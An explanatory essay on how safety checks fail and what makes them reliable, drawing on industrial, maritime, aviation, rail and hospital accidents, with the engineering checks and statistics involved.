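### The wrong flange at Deer Park

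In the accident at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, on 10 October 2024, the permit covered the right pipe, but workers opened a different one. Better links between permits would not have prevented this. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the accident in *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

The refinery had two identical sets of equipment for separating hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. Operators had emptied and isolated one set for maintenance while the other kept running. The pipes of the two sets were only five feet apart in places, and neither had a label.

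That morning an operator gave a contractor, Repcon, a permit to remove 15 blinds, metal plates that blocked the pipes during maintenance. Two of them were in pipes that normally carried hydrogen sulphide. The permit included the note "Ops present for each break", meaning that an operator had to be there when workers opened a line. Here is how the job then changed hands:

1. The operator walked round with Repcon's foreman and four boilermakers and showed them that the pipes at the first 13 blinds had no pressure in them. He left out the last two because he expected to be present when the crew opened them.
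2. He watched the crew remove 12 blinds and then left to do other work. The foreman thought he had permission to carry on, and took the note to apply only to the first opening of the day.
3. At about 15:30 the operator briefed his replacement and went home.
4. Two boilermakers climbed up to one of the last blinds, number 407, with no operator present. They had spent the previous days in a neighbouring unit that was completely shut down, and thought this one was too. The refinery had told their foreman otherwise, but the information had not reached them.

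The tag for blind 407 hung on a railing above the pipe, where the boilermakers did not see it. They looked instead for the kind of red locking device they had used in the neighbouring unit. They found one on the pipe that was in operation and began to unbolt that pipe. At 16:23 the joint burst open. The gas killed one of them and a man working downwind in the next unit.

The right joint even carried a completed mark, a cross inside a circle. Three people were each supposed to add one stroke to show that they had all identified the place. But the night crew had made this mark when installing the blinds, and nobody had to erase such marks afterwards. One operator complained to investigators that all the flanges already had them. A completed mark doesn't help later workers if they can't tell which job it belongs to.

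Someone had also ticked a box on the permit to show they had reviewed conflicting work nearby, although dozens of contractors were working downwind. The procedure called for a separate form to document this review, but nobody had completed one. An operator described the box to investigators as "one of the boxes that you check". The refinery had set up permit audits after finding that completed permits did not match its procedures, but it had not kept the audits going.

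The CSB thinks a separate permit for the two dangerous blinds, which the refinery's own rules already required, would probably have prevented the accident. This is persuasive because the crew would have had to wait for an operator to bring that permit before starting on those blinds, whereas they could miss or misread a note on a permit they already held. An extra signature on the original form would have helped much less.

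Since the accident, the worker who will open a joint has had to sign a tag on the blind, and anyone who takes over must sign it too. Signing at the place where a mistake would happen should help the crew find the right joint, but not if the operators have tagged the wrong one. The CSB describes such a case at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, in May 2025. Operators had emptied and tagged one device, while the permit correctly named its twin on a live chlorine line. The contractors followed the permit and released about 8,000 pounds of chlorine. Testing for pressure would address both mistakes, provided the crew tested the pipe they were about to open.

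### How to tell whether anyone checked

The most direct method is to watch people work. Levy's observers found a gap that the hospital's forms would not have revealed. But people behave differently when watched, and observers disagree about what they see. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses both assessed surgical time-outs, and their results differed significantly on 10 of 11 items. Berman counted 15 deviations per flight, whereas an earlier programme that Dismukes and Berman cite had recorded 1.84 errors per flight. Most of that difference probably reflects different thresholds for which lapses were too minor to record, so an airline that switched from the earlier method to Berman's could appear to make eight times as many errors even if its crews performed no differently.

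Observers also struggle to see the check itself. Berman judged whether pilots had looked at a control by the direction of their heads, which can mislead either way. Salgado, Barber and Danic scored audio recordings from operating theatres, which removes the need for an observer in the room and lets several people score the same conversation. A recording can show whether anyone asked about allergies, but not whether the person who answered had looked at the chart.

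Timestamps take less effort to use, and they cover every check instead of a sample. If a 13-item time-out needs at least three seconds an item, a team can't have done it aloud in less than 39 seconds. An operator who approves a permit one minute after receiving it can't have inspected a valve that is a five-minute walk away. The same test can identify people who approve an AI agent's action before they have had time to read it. But a nurse who does every check properly and enters them all at the end will look equally suspicious, so managers should ask what happened before drawing conclusions. A long interval is even harder to interpret, since the person may have been doing something else. Once staff know about the threshold, some will wait until it has passed before they click.

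Planting errors tests whether a check can find them. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The result is a detection rate, which neither a signature nor a timestamp can provide. Measuring a good checker takes many planted errors, though. Someone who finds 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% in the long run (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). The errors must also resemble real ones without being dangerous. A hospital can put the wrong drug in a simulated patient's tray, but a refinery can't leave a live line open to see whether the fitter notices. Staff who suspect a test may also check more carefully than usual.

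Finally, a record with no faults can suggest that checks were not done properly. Suppose that 1% of items are wrong. If every item were checked and recorded honestly, the chance of 500 consecutive passes would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. A folder of 500 perfect forms would then be good evidence that people were not checking, or not recording what they found. If only 0.1% of items were wrong, honest checking would produce the same folder about 61% of the time, so it would be weak evidence. This test therefore requires an estimate of the fault rate that doesn't come from the forms. Cullen criticised Piper Alpha's senior managers for making the opposite inference, taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working.

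A perfect record can also have an innocent explanation. A nurse who finds that a patient has not had the antibiotic will get the anaesthetist to give it and then tick the box. The check has worked, but the form looks the same as one from an operation where nothing was wrong. Adding a third option, "found wrong and corrected", would preserve this information, as long as managers did not treat each such entry as a failure by the ward that reported it.

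## Silence and a colleague's assent taken as confirmation

A ticked box is at least a claim that somebody checked, but in many operations nobody makes even that claim. Without anyone saying anything false, a captain can sail because he has heard of no problem, a pilot can take a colleague's reply as a second sighting, or a stationmaster can pass on an object without reading it because he assumes the last person to hold it did.

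### No report from the car deck

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium on the evening of 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. As it gained speed, water poured onto the car deck, and it capsized just outside the harbour. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary by MAIB, the British investigation agency set up as a result.

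Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal inquiry, found why nobody had closed the doors. The assistant bosun, whose job it was, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last man on the car deck, but he had never regarded the doors as part of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were secure, but in practice officers took this to mean checking that someone was ready at the controls. The chief officer thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and went up to the bridge, where he was also due. The captain saw him arrive and didn't ask about the doors, which were not visible from there.

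The company's standing orders told captains to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a deficiency. This works only if somebody knows about the deficiency, and on the Herald, the man best placed to report the open doors was asleep when he should have closed them.

Suppose that the doors are open at 10 in every 100,000 departures, and that in 80% of those cases nobody notices in time to tell the captain. If the captain takes silence as confirmation, the risk of sailing with the doors open falls only to 8 in 100,000. If the captain instead waits for someone to say "doors closed", and the crew wrongly say it from habit in 10% of the open-door cases, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but the advantage of waiting for a report doesn't depend on them much. If a crewman is asleep or the telephone is broken, the ship is delayed, whereas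 a captain who relied on silence would sail.

The captain could have asked the chief officer as he walked in. It would have been more reliable for the chief officer to stay on the car deck until the doors closed, which Sheen found would have taken less than three minutes. The ship was already five minutes late, and officers felt pressure to leave as soon as loading finished.

In 1985, one of the company's captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. A manager replied, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. International rules now require door indicators on the bridge of such ferries, designed so that a fault in the system does not look like a closed door.

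### The call that never reached the tower

Washington's Reagan National Airport has a similar arrangement for the president's helicopter. The crew must call the tower three minutes before lift-off, and the tower then stops all departures. If the tower hears no call, departures continue. The controllers can't tell whether the crew has no plans to fly or has a radio that can't reach them.

On 4 August 2026 the crew made the call from the Ellipse, a park near the White House, but the tower's radio did not receive it. They tried again 43 seconds later, but the helicopter controller heard only a broken transmission and said so on the frequency. An attempt to relay the message through a nearby military base also failed. The NTSB reports that the crew took off anyway and got through once they had climbed high enough. By then another controller, on a separate frequency, had cleared an Envoy Air jet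 to take off, and it was just leaving the runway.

The FAA preliminarily estimates that the two aircraft came within 0.82 nautical miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically of each other. The rule there requires 1.5 miles or 500 feet of separation, so the vertical distance alone would satisfy it, although the NTSB is still checking the distances and has not yet given a cause. This was much less dangerous than the 2025 midair collision near the same airport, but the halt to departures that specially protects a presidential flight was not in place.

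People on both sides had reason to suspect a problem. The helicopter crew knew that nobody had acknowledged their call. According to Airways, the outgoing helicopter controller had told the replacement about 20 minutes earlier to expect a VIP flight. After the unreadable transmission, the replacement had two minutes and 14 seconds to ask the runway controller to hold the jet, which would have briefly delayed one airliner. Waiting on the ground for an acknowledgement would have been harder for the crew, because the radio could not work from where they stood and keeping a president in a parked helicopter has its own risks. They needed another way to reach the tower, such as a telephone.

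Five days before the incident, controllers had already told the helicopter squadron that they were not getting the required calls, and the squadron said that communications "had been spotty". They agreed to try relaying messages when this happened. Evidently nobody told the technicians, who had no record of any trouble with the frequency. After the incident, the technicians found that hills, buildings or another obstruction left no adequate line of sight between the Ellipse and the radio site. The FAA moved the radios to the top of the tower, and test calls from the Ellipse then worked. The move makes calls more likely to arrive, but does not by itself change what happens when a call fails to arrive.

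### "Tally two" over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress of the military's investigations, reports that the pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically, got no useful answer, and twice told the crew of an AWACS radar plane about the failed attempts. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots. Each pilot then flew past once, at a speed and distance that made it unlikely he would see the helicopters' markings.

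The lead pilot took the two helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The accident board concluded that the lead had reasonably understood this to mean that the wingman had also seen two Hinds. The wingman said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

Asking "What type are they?" would have removed the ambiguity. A wingman who hadn't identified the helicopters would have had to say so or guess. The question is just as quick to ask, though making another pass to answer it might have taken a minute or two.

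The misunderstanding may not have mattered. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied. If so, the lead was no longer waiting for a second opinion, and a clearer question would have helped only if he had been willing to wait for the answer.

Another check was available by radio. Standing orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, partly to slow things down while commanders looked into it. The pilots didn't do so. The accident board thought the omission unimportant because the officer knew about the interception anyway, and the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. This is a poor reason to dismiss it, because the pilots could take the officer's silence as approval, while he could take the lack of a report as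 a sign that they needed no help. Officials told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency, so a short delay to report would have done little harm.

After the shootdown, the military changed the rules of engagement and put the Black Hawks' flight times in the daily flying orders, which had previously said only "as required". A fighter pilot could then learn that friendly helicopters were in the area without having to recognise one at high speed. Many other things had gone wrong before anyone said "Tally two". Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, treat the shootdown as a failure of control at every level of the operation.

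### The tablet nobody read

On 26 January 1921, a slow train and an express collided head-on about a mile from Abermule in Wales, killing seventeen people. The line was single-track, and a driver was allowed to enter a section only with the metal tablet for that section. Linked instruments at the two ends of the section would release only one tablet at a time. The slow train had left Abermule for Newtown with the tablet for the section it had just come from. Several people had held that tablet, which had the name of its section written on it.

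J. W. Pringle's report for the Ministry of Transport (1921) describes a failed tablet exchange at Abermule, where there were two tracks and two trains were due to pass each other. At 11:56 a porter released a tablet at Newtown for the express and told nobody. About six minutes later the slow train arrived, and a 15-year-old clerk took its tablet and gave it to Frank Lewis, the relief stationmaster. The clerk remembered saying "Change this tablet, Frank", but Lewis thought the train was going on and the clerk had already made the exchange. Lewis ran to the engine and handed the fireman the same tablet the train had just given up.

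| Person | What he apparently assumed | What could have corrected him |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Lewis would exchange the tablet | Staying to see it done |
| Lewis | The clerk had exchanged it | The names on the tablet, or the instrument |
| Fireman and driver | Lewis had brought the right one | The names on the tablet |
| Porter | The trains would now pass at Newtown | Asking Lewis |

The porter's mistake is the strangest, because he knew he had released a tablet for the express. He had gone to set the points for it but couldn't move the lever. Then he saw Lewis waving the slow train off, decided the plan must have changed, and helped to clear the signal.

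Reading the tablet would have taken a second or two. The names of the stations at each end of the section were in raised letters, and at Newtown the express's fireman had read his tablet and passed it to the driver to read. After the collision, he crawled under a wrecked carriage to look for it and found both trains' tablets. Both had the number 18, so the number alone could not distinguish them.

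People suggested giving each section's tablets a different colour. Pringle doubted this would help, because colours fade and, more importantly, nobody at Abermule had looked at the tablet. He preferred to link the tablets electrically to the signals, so that staff could not clear the signal into a section without first withdrawing a tablet for it. At Abermule, the signal would have stayed at danger because the only tablet the system could release was already on the express. He also wanted fewer people to handle the instruments.

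### A transplant that each side thought the other had matched

On 7 February 2003, surgeons at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave 17-year-old Jesica Santillan a heart and lungs from a donor with the wrong blood type. The donor was type A and she was type O. The national organ network's computerised matching system was supposed to prevent this, according to *Lung Transplants in the Twenty-First Century*.

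But the search had not selected her. Relias Media's *Error occurred when confirming blood type* reports that the regional organ agency had found two possible recipients at Duke, both type A. The surgeon, James Jaggers, declined the offer for one of them because that patient was not ready, and asked about Santillan by name. The agency called back and offered him the organs. Duke Health's *Chronology of Events Regarding Jesica Santillan* says he assumed the agency would have released the organs only if they were a match. The agency may have assumed that a surgeon who asked for organs for a particular patient had already considered her blood type.

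Another surgeon travelled to the donor's hospital, examined the organs, read the donor's file and reported that the organs were of good quality. Staff at a Duke laboratory discovered the mismatch, but they called at about 10 pm, when the new organs were already in place. Santillan had a second transplant on 20 February and died two days later.

No one compared the donor's and recipient's blood types before the organs were removed, though doing so would have taken only a few seconds on a telephone call that was already taking place. *Duke Releases Letter to UNOS Concerning Jesica Santillan* (Fulkerson, 2003) describes the hospital's new procedure, which requires the transplant surgeon, the transplant coordinator and the surgeon collecting the organs each to confirm compatibility.

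Three checkers could easily come to rely on one another, as nurses do when they double-check a drug. This is less likely at Duke because they consult different sources. The transplant surgeon compares the donor's details with the hospital's database, the coordinator phones the organ agency, and the collecting surgeon compares the donor's file with the recipient's details. The collecting surgeon's check seems the most useful because it is done beside the original file while there is still time to stop.

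### Does it help to have more people present?

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to do less about a problem when other people could also deal with it. Unlike social loafing, it can mean that nobody starts the task at all. In a well-known experiment from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. The more listeners a student thought there were, the less likely that student was to get help before the seizure ended:

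| Listeners, including the student | Students who got help | Chance that at least one would, if all behaved like this | Chance if all behaved like a lone listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 99.99% |

The last two columns are calculated by treating the listeners' decisions as independent. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. By this calculation, the four extra listeners added nothing to the chance that someone would act. The three figures in the third column are so close partly by luck, since there were only 52 students. A seizure is also very different from a routine check, but anyone who counts five people on a car deck as five chances to notice an open door is probably being too optimistic.

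The bosun on the Herald is a good example of diffusion of responsibility. He was there, but thought the doors were somebody else's job. Lewis at Abermule, by contrast, had accepted responsibility for the tablet and was running to deliver it, but he was mistaken about what the clerk had done. Jaggers made a similar mistake about the organ agency.

The two problems need different remedies. Giving one person clear responsibility helps when everyone is leaving the job to someone else, though on the Herald the person responsible was asleep. Clear responsibility would have done little for Lewis, who needed to look at the tablet. Pringle's report recommends both stricter rules about who does what and the electrical link to the signals. The link is better protection against Lewis's mistake, because it would work even when the responsible person was sure everything was in order.

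### The days when the assumption was right

Inquiries begin after an assumption has turned out to be false. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how obvious it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Pringle found the events at Abermule almost incredible, yet Lewis had known the clerk to exchange tablets correctly before.

The safety record also seemed reassuring. The line had used tablets since 1890, and the Ministry of Transport report says that people considered an accident so unlikely "as to be negligible". The transport minister told Parliament that the company had had only one other single-line accident since it introduced tablets (Hansard, 1921). This was presumably the collision of two goods trains at Parkhall that the Board of Trade (1918) investigated.

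At Abermule, trains were due to pass each other twice a day in 1921. If they had done so every weekday since 1890, staff would have handled about 19,000 such meetings without a collision. But even if the risk had been one in 6,300 per meeting, or about one collision every ten years, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through all 19,000 safely. The record is even weaker evidence that it was safe to let teenagers work the instruments, which may have gone on for only a few of those years.

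A clean accident record also omits the days when the assumption was wrong but no accident followed. Sheen learned of at least five earlier occasions when the company's ferries had sailed with doors open, including one in 1983 when the assistant bosun had fallen asleep. At Washington, controllers had already missed required calls from the president's helicopters. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the AWACS officer's order to break off an interception.

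Somebody knew about these warnings at the time, so criticism does not have to rely on hindsight. The warnings also change who deserves the criticism, because some of the ferry company's managers knew that ships had sailed with open doors but did not tell all the captains. A captain who had never heard of such a case had much better grounds for trusting silence than the managers who rejected the indicator lights.

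Even with the near misses, inquiries can't show how much a check is worth, because they don't record how often people did it on ordinary days and what they found. This hardly matters when the check is quick. Reading the tablet for one second at each of those 19,000 meetings would have taken a little over five hours in 30 years. Keeping an officer on the car deck takes longer. At three minutes a departure, a ferry that sailed four times a day would spend about 73 hours a year waiting, and before the disaster it would have been reasonable to ask whether that was worthwhile. With a light on the bridge, the officer could go up while the doors were closing, and the captain would only need to glance at the panel before leaving.

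## Testing the condition itself before acting

The bridge panel on a modern ferry takes its reading from the doors, so the captain doesn't have to rely on what the crew say or fail to say. Other direct checks also get their evidence from the precondition, but they differ in how much they leave to the person about to act. A railway interlocking keeps a signaller from clearing the wrong signal. Red lights on a taxiway work only if the driver stops, and a barcode scanner does nothing until a nurse picks it up. This table starts with the checks that leave least to human choice:

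| Check | Evidence it uses | Result if the condition is false | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | Position of switches, trains on the track | Signal stays red | Rust on the rails hides a train |
| Token instrument | Whether a token is already out | No second token comes out | An electrical fault releases one |
| Runway status lights | Radar and transponder positions | Lights turn red | Lights stay dark if the system misses an aircraft |
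| Attempted start | Whether the machine moves | Machine starts | Something else is keeping it still |
| Voltage test | Voltage on the conductors | Tester shows voltage | Tester is broken |
| Carbon dioxide measurement | Gas leaving a breathing tube | No sustained trace | Gas from the stomach gives a brief trace |
| Barcode scan | Codes on wristband and drug | Warning on the screen | The wristband code is not on the patient |

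### Keeping the signal red until the line is clear

A signaller at a junction could cause an accident by clearing a signal while the switches point the wrong way, or by moving the switches after clearing it. Interlocking prevents both. In a mechanical signal box, a signal lever won't move until the levers for the switches on that route are in the right position. Pulling the signal lever then locks the switch levers. Newer systems do the same with relays or software.

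A lever in the right position doesn't prove that the rail has moved, because the rod between them may have broken. Railways therefore also put electrical contacts at the switch. In American railway signalling, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* requires these contacts to interrupt or short the circuit if a quarter-inch gap opens at a hand-operated switch where an approaching train could go either way.

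Many railways detect trains with a track circuit. A current flows through the rails and energises a relay, which allows the signal to clear. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire also turns the signal red, as do most broken rails. American rules require this "closed circuit principle" for nearly all circuits that affect train safety.

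Railways used to leave signals at clear unless there was a reason to stop a train. During a blizzard at Abbots Ripton in England in 1876, snow and ice held signals in the clear position. An express ran into a coal train, a second express hit the wreckage, and 13 people died.

Track circuits can still fail dangerously when rust, sand or grease insulates the wheels from the rails, making an occupied track look empty. The American rules don't treat this as a violation in itself, but railways that know of such conditions must take other measures to protect trains.

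Token instruments test a simpler condition, whether a token for the section is already out. Someone at the other end must also agree to accept the train before the instrument releases a token. The tablets for neighbouring sections had different notches, so a tablet would not fit the wrong instrument. At Abermule, the mismatch would have exposed the mistake if Lewis had tried to exchange the tablet himself.

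Pringle recommended linking the signal to the instrument, which closes this loophole. On some lines, withdrawing a token releases the signal lever for only one pull. Many British single lines still lacked the link well into the 1960s.

The instruments can also fail. In the 1918 collision on the same railway company's line, both drivers had a correct token for the section. The instruments had released two tokens at once because the wires linking them also carried telephone calls, and possibly also because bad weather had caused a fault.

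Railways can deliberately weaken the token system to run more trains. When one train is to follow another, the first driver may see the token and take a written ticket, leaving the token for the second driver. In August 2019, two passenger trains on a small English railway entered the same single-track section from opposite ends and stopped 312 metres apart. *Serious operating irregularity at Romney Sands, 28 August 2019* (2019), by Britain's rail accident investigators, highlights the particular risk of working with tablets and tickets and calls for additional safeguards where safety otherwise depends on people's actions.

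A verbal order to pass a red signal, like the one at Tempi, bypasses interlocking completely. Railways need a way to keep trains moving when equipment fails, but the fallback can preserve the original test. When token instruments break down in Britain, the railway can appoint a *pilotman*, who wears a red armband and takes the place of the token. He rides with the driver, or gives the driver a ticket in person if another train will follow in the same direction. Because there is only one pilotman, he can't authorise trains from both ends of the line at once.

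### Lights that don't depend on the controller's clearance

Runway status lights warn pilots and drivers but can't physically stop them. In *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights*, Eggert, Howes and colleagues describe how engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the lights for the FAA. The system combines transponder signals with radar to locate aircraft and vehicles. Software then works out whether each one is stopped, taxiing, landing or taking off, and estimates where it could be in the next 20 to 30 seconds.

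Runway status lights come in two sets. Entrance lights face anyone about to enter or cross the runway. According to the FAA's *Runway Status Lights*, they come on when a landing aircraft is about a mile from the runway or an aircraft taking off reaches 30 knots. Take-off hold lights face an aircraft lined up to depart and come on if something else is on the runway ahead or about to enter it.

The software that controls the lights has no access to radio conversations, so the lights stay on even if a controller clears a truck by mistake. But the lights and the tower's alarm use the same surveillance data, so an aircraft missing from that data could cause both to fail.

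Drivers, like pilots, must stop at red entrance lights even if they have a clearance, and tell the tower why they stopped. The FAA's *Runway Status Lights Vehicle Operator Reference Guide* also requires drivers to leave the runway immediately and notify the tower if the lights come on after the vehicle has passed the hold line. Dark lights are never permission to proceed, so the driver also needs a clearance.

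This rule matters because the lights are also dark when the system is off. A tower supervisor can shut it down if it disrupts traffic or seems unsafe, but must warn pilots by issuing a notice and updating the airport's recorded information.

During the first trial, at Dallas/Fort Worth in 2005, controllers could tell drivers to disregard red lights if a quick, safe crossing was possible. This exception defeats much of the lights' purpose, because a controller who has forgotten a landing aircraft will also think the crossing is safe. The FAA's current guide for drivers does not include the exception.

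### What the runway lights have achieved

The Dallas trial tested whether the entrance lights came on at the right times. Over three months on one runway, Eggert and colleagues recorded about 27,000 take-offs and landings and 36,000 crossings. They found 114 faults, or about one per 237 take-offs and landings. In roughly 40% of the faults, the lights were dark when they should have been red. Most of the other faults were false reds, and about a tenth interfered with a safe crossing.

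Few pilots encountered a faulty light, because usually nobody was waiting at the crossing. But when a pilot with a clearance did see red, the warning would nearly always have been false or late. There were about a dozen cases of interference, in which the light needlessly conflicted with a clearance. At the national rate of roughly 5.2 runway incursions per million take-offs and landings, the trial would be expected to include about 0.14 incursions of any kind. Even at ten times that rate, needless conflicts would have outnumbered real ones by about eight or nine to one. Stopping for a false red does little harm, but a pilot who has done it several times may be slower to believe the next red light.

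The trial was too short to measure the effect on accidents, but Eggert and colleagues found one case in which a controller cancelled a crossing clearance at night after seeing the red lights from the tower. Their review of past incursions suggested that the complete system would have warned at least one of the pilots in about 65% of cases.

The FAA has since published a much stronger result. *Runway Status Lights Now Fully Operational* (2019) reports that the average incursion rate fell by 52% at the 15 airports where the lights were in operation in 2017, and it credits the lights with 15,484 "potential saves". The announcement doesn't give the periods compared, the severity of the incursions or any figures for airports without lights, and it doesn't define a potential save. Around 2005 the whole country had about one incursion a day, so 15,484 would have been more than 40 years' worth. The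 FAA later broadened its definition of an incursion, but potential saves are still probably much more common than prevented incursions.

The choice of airports could also exaggerate the benefit. Los Angeles got an early version of the lights after recording more runway safety violations than any other American airport between 1999 and 2007. An airport with an unusually bad record tends to improve even without new equipment, because part of that record was bad luck.

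Ison (2020), in *Analysis of Runway Incursion Trends*, found no sign of the improvement at Los Angeles or Dallas. The number of serious incursions did not change significantly, and one of the less serious categories rose at both airports. This is weak evidence against the lights. The FAA broadened its definition of an incursion in 2008, which added many minor incidents to the later years. Los Angeles also had only six serious incursions in the 12 years before the system became fully operational and one in the next five. The chance of exactly one in five years was 21% if the old rate had continued and 36% if the lights had halved it, so the result is consistent with either.

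James Fee, the FAA's runway safety manager, acknowledged in Aviation Week's *FAA Says RWSL Reducing Severity Of Incursions* that it was difficult to prove runway status lights (RWSL) had an effect, though the agency believed incursions had become less severe. A fair test would compare similar airports with and without the lights over the same years, using the same definition of an incursion throughout. The FAA could also have randomized the order in which it installed the lights at airports due to get them.

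Pilots and drivers sometimes go past the lights, as the LaGuardia fire crew did. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator, describes an Airbus crew who began a take-off at Fort Lauderdale in January 2016 while the hold lights were red and a truck was on the runway. The controller had cleared them by mistake, and stopped them after the tower's alarm sounded. The captain remembered the lights going out as the aircraft accelerated, and didn't know they were designed to go out early.

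### Pressing the start button and testing for voltage

The person doing a job can also test the condition just before starting. A mechanic who has locked a conveyor's power switch makes sure nobody is near the belt, presses "start", and then returns the control to "off". If the conveyor moves, the mechanic has locked the wrong switch or missed another power supply.

If the conveyor doesn't start when the mechanic tries it, it may be isolated, or an open guard may be keeping it still while the power is on. If the mechanic saw it running a minute earlier, stopped it and locked the switch without changing anything else, its failure to restart is good evidence of isolation. The evidence is weaker if the conveyor has been idle for a week, because a blown fuse or a tripped emergency stop could also explain the result.

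Pressing "start" also can't reveal every kind of energy. A motor may fail to turn because one of its three supply wires has failed, while the other two are still live, so a worker needs to test for voltage before touching electrical parts. A raised press can fall even with the power off.

A voltage tester normally shows nothing when a circuit is dead, but it also shows nothing if its battery is flat or a lead is broken. Electricians deal with this by testing the tester:

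1. They try it on a known live source or a proving unit and see that it responds.
2. They test the conductors they are about to touch, against each other and against earth.
3. They try the known source again.

Checking the tester again after the test catches one that failed after the first check. For circuits above 600 volts, OSHA's electrical rules require this second check. The rules also require workers to look for voltage from unexpected sources, such as a generator feeding a circuit from the other end. The tester will miss a supply that is off during the test and comes on later, so the lock has to stay on.

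### Carbon dioxide from a breathing tube

An anaesthetist or paramedic trying to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe can put it into the oesophagus by mistake. Air then enters the stomach, and the patient may die within minutes. The usual signs of correct placement can be misleading, because the chest may still seem to rise, mist can form inside the tube, and sounds from the stomach can be mistaken for breathing.

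Carbon dioxide is better evidence because the blood carries it to the lungs. A *capnograph* measures it in the gas leaving the tube and draws a wave for each breath. If the tube is in the oesophagus, there will be no sustained wave. The stomach may contain some carbon dioxide from a fizzy drink or earlier breaths through a mask, but this soon washes out. A 2022 international guideline therefore recommends checking for a clear wave over at least seven breaths.

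Silvestri and colleagues (2005) studied patients whom ambulance crews had intubated before taking them to a Florida trauma centre. None of the 93 patients with continuous carbon dioxide monitoring arrived with a misplaced tube that the crew had not noticed, compared with 14 of the 60 patients without it (23%). The crews were not randomly assigned, so those who used the monitor may also have been more skilled or had easier cases. But differences in skill would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. With no failures in 93 patients, the true rate with monitoring could still be as high as about 3%.

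Reviewers in a British audit of serious airway complications, published in 2011, concluded that failure to use capnography probably contributed to more than 70% of the airway-related deaths in intensive care that they examined. They judged individual cases without a comparison group, but their conclusion is consistent with both the Florida results and the physiology.

Staff can also see a flat trace and explain it away. In some of the British cases, they attributed it to cardiac arrest, although chest compressions usually move enough blood to produce some carbon dioxide. A blocked sampling line or very severe asthma can occasionally flatten the trace when the tube is in the right place. It is safer to assume the tube is misplaced until another direct check, such as looking at it with a video laryngoscope, shows otherwise.

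### Scanning the patient and the drug

A nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's package at the bedside. The computer compares both codes with the current prescriptions and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, listed dose or time does not match.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, measured the effect at a large Boston hospital. They observed 14,041 doses on units with and without the system:

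| | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potential harm from those errors | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The system therefore seems to have prevented one potentially harmful error for about every 67 doses. The researchers judged whether errors could have caused harm and did not count injured patients. The hospital introduced electronic medication records at the same time, which eliminated errors from copying prescriptions by hand. Because the figures measure both changes together, we can't tell from them how much the scanner contributed.

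Unlike a second nurse, a barcode scanner can't be influenced by hearing the expected answer, but it checks less than people tend to assume. A nurse who draws up 5 mg of morphine instead of 0.5 mg will still scan the right code, because the code is on the ampoule and the scanner can't measure what is in the syringe. The computer will also accept a drug that matches a wrong prescription.

Nurses don't always scan the patient or the drug they are about to give. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround found at five American hospitals. Some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts or scanners. Others scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them together. If the code is on the door, the computer will accept it whoever is in the bed, so the scan no longer verifies the patient's identity.

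Nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications in the records that Koppel and colleagues analysed. They found 31 causes of workarounds, including soaked wristbands, torn labels, flat batteries, poor wireless connections and emergencies. A hospital that wants nurses to scan every dose needs spare scanners, printable wristbands and a pharmacy that labels every drug, because disciplining nurses won't make damaged wristbands or labels readable.

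### When a true result expires

A check can be correct when someone does it and wrong by the time anyone acts on it. In the valve example, the risk was about 0.1% just after a clean test and about 0.6% by the time the fitter loosened the first bolt. Suppose that this took 40 minutes and that other crews reopen valves at a steady rate. The risk at time t is

P(open at t) = 1 − (1 − r) × e^(−λt)

where r is the risk just after the test and λ is the rate of reopening, about 0.0075 per hour. After five minutes the risk is 0.17%, and after about 72 minutes it is back to 1%, the figure from before the test. If the fitter leaves the job until the next shift eight hours later, it is almost 6%.

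Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program may check that a file is safe, but someone could replace the file before the program opens it.

The best remedy is to keep the condition from changing until the job is finished. Each worker on a locked-out machine can fit a personal padlock and keep the key, so nobody can restore the power until the last person has removed their padlock. A train driver carries a token through a single-track section, and the instruments can't release another token until someone puts it back.

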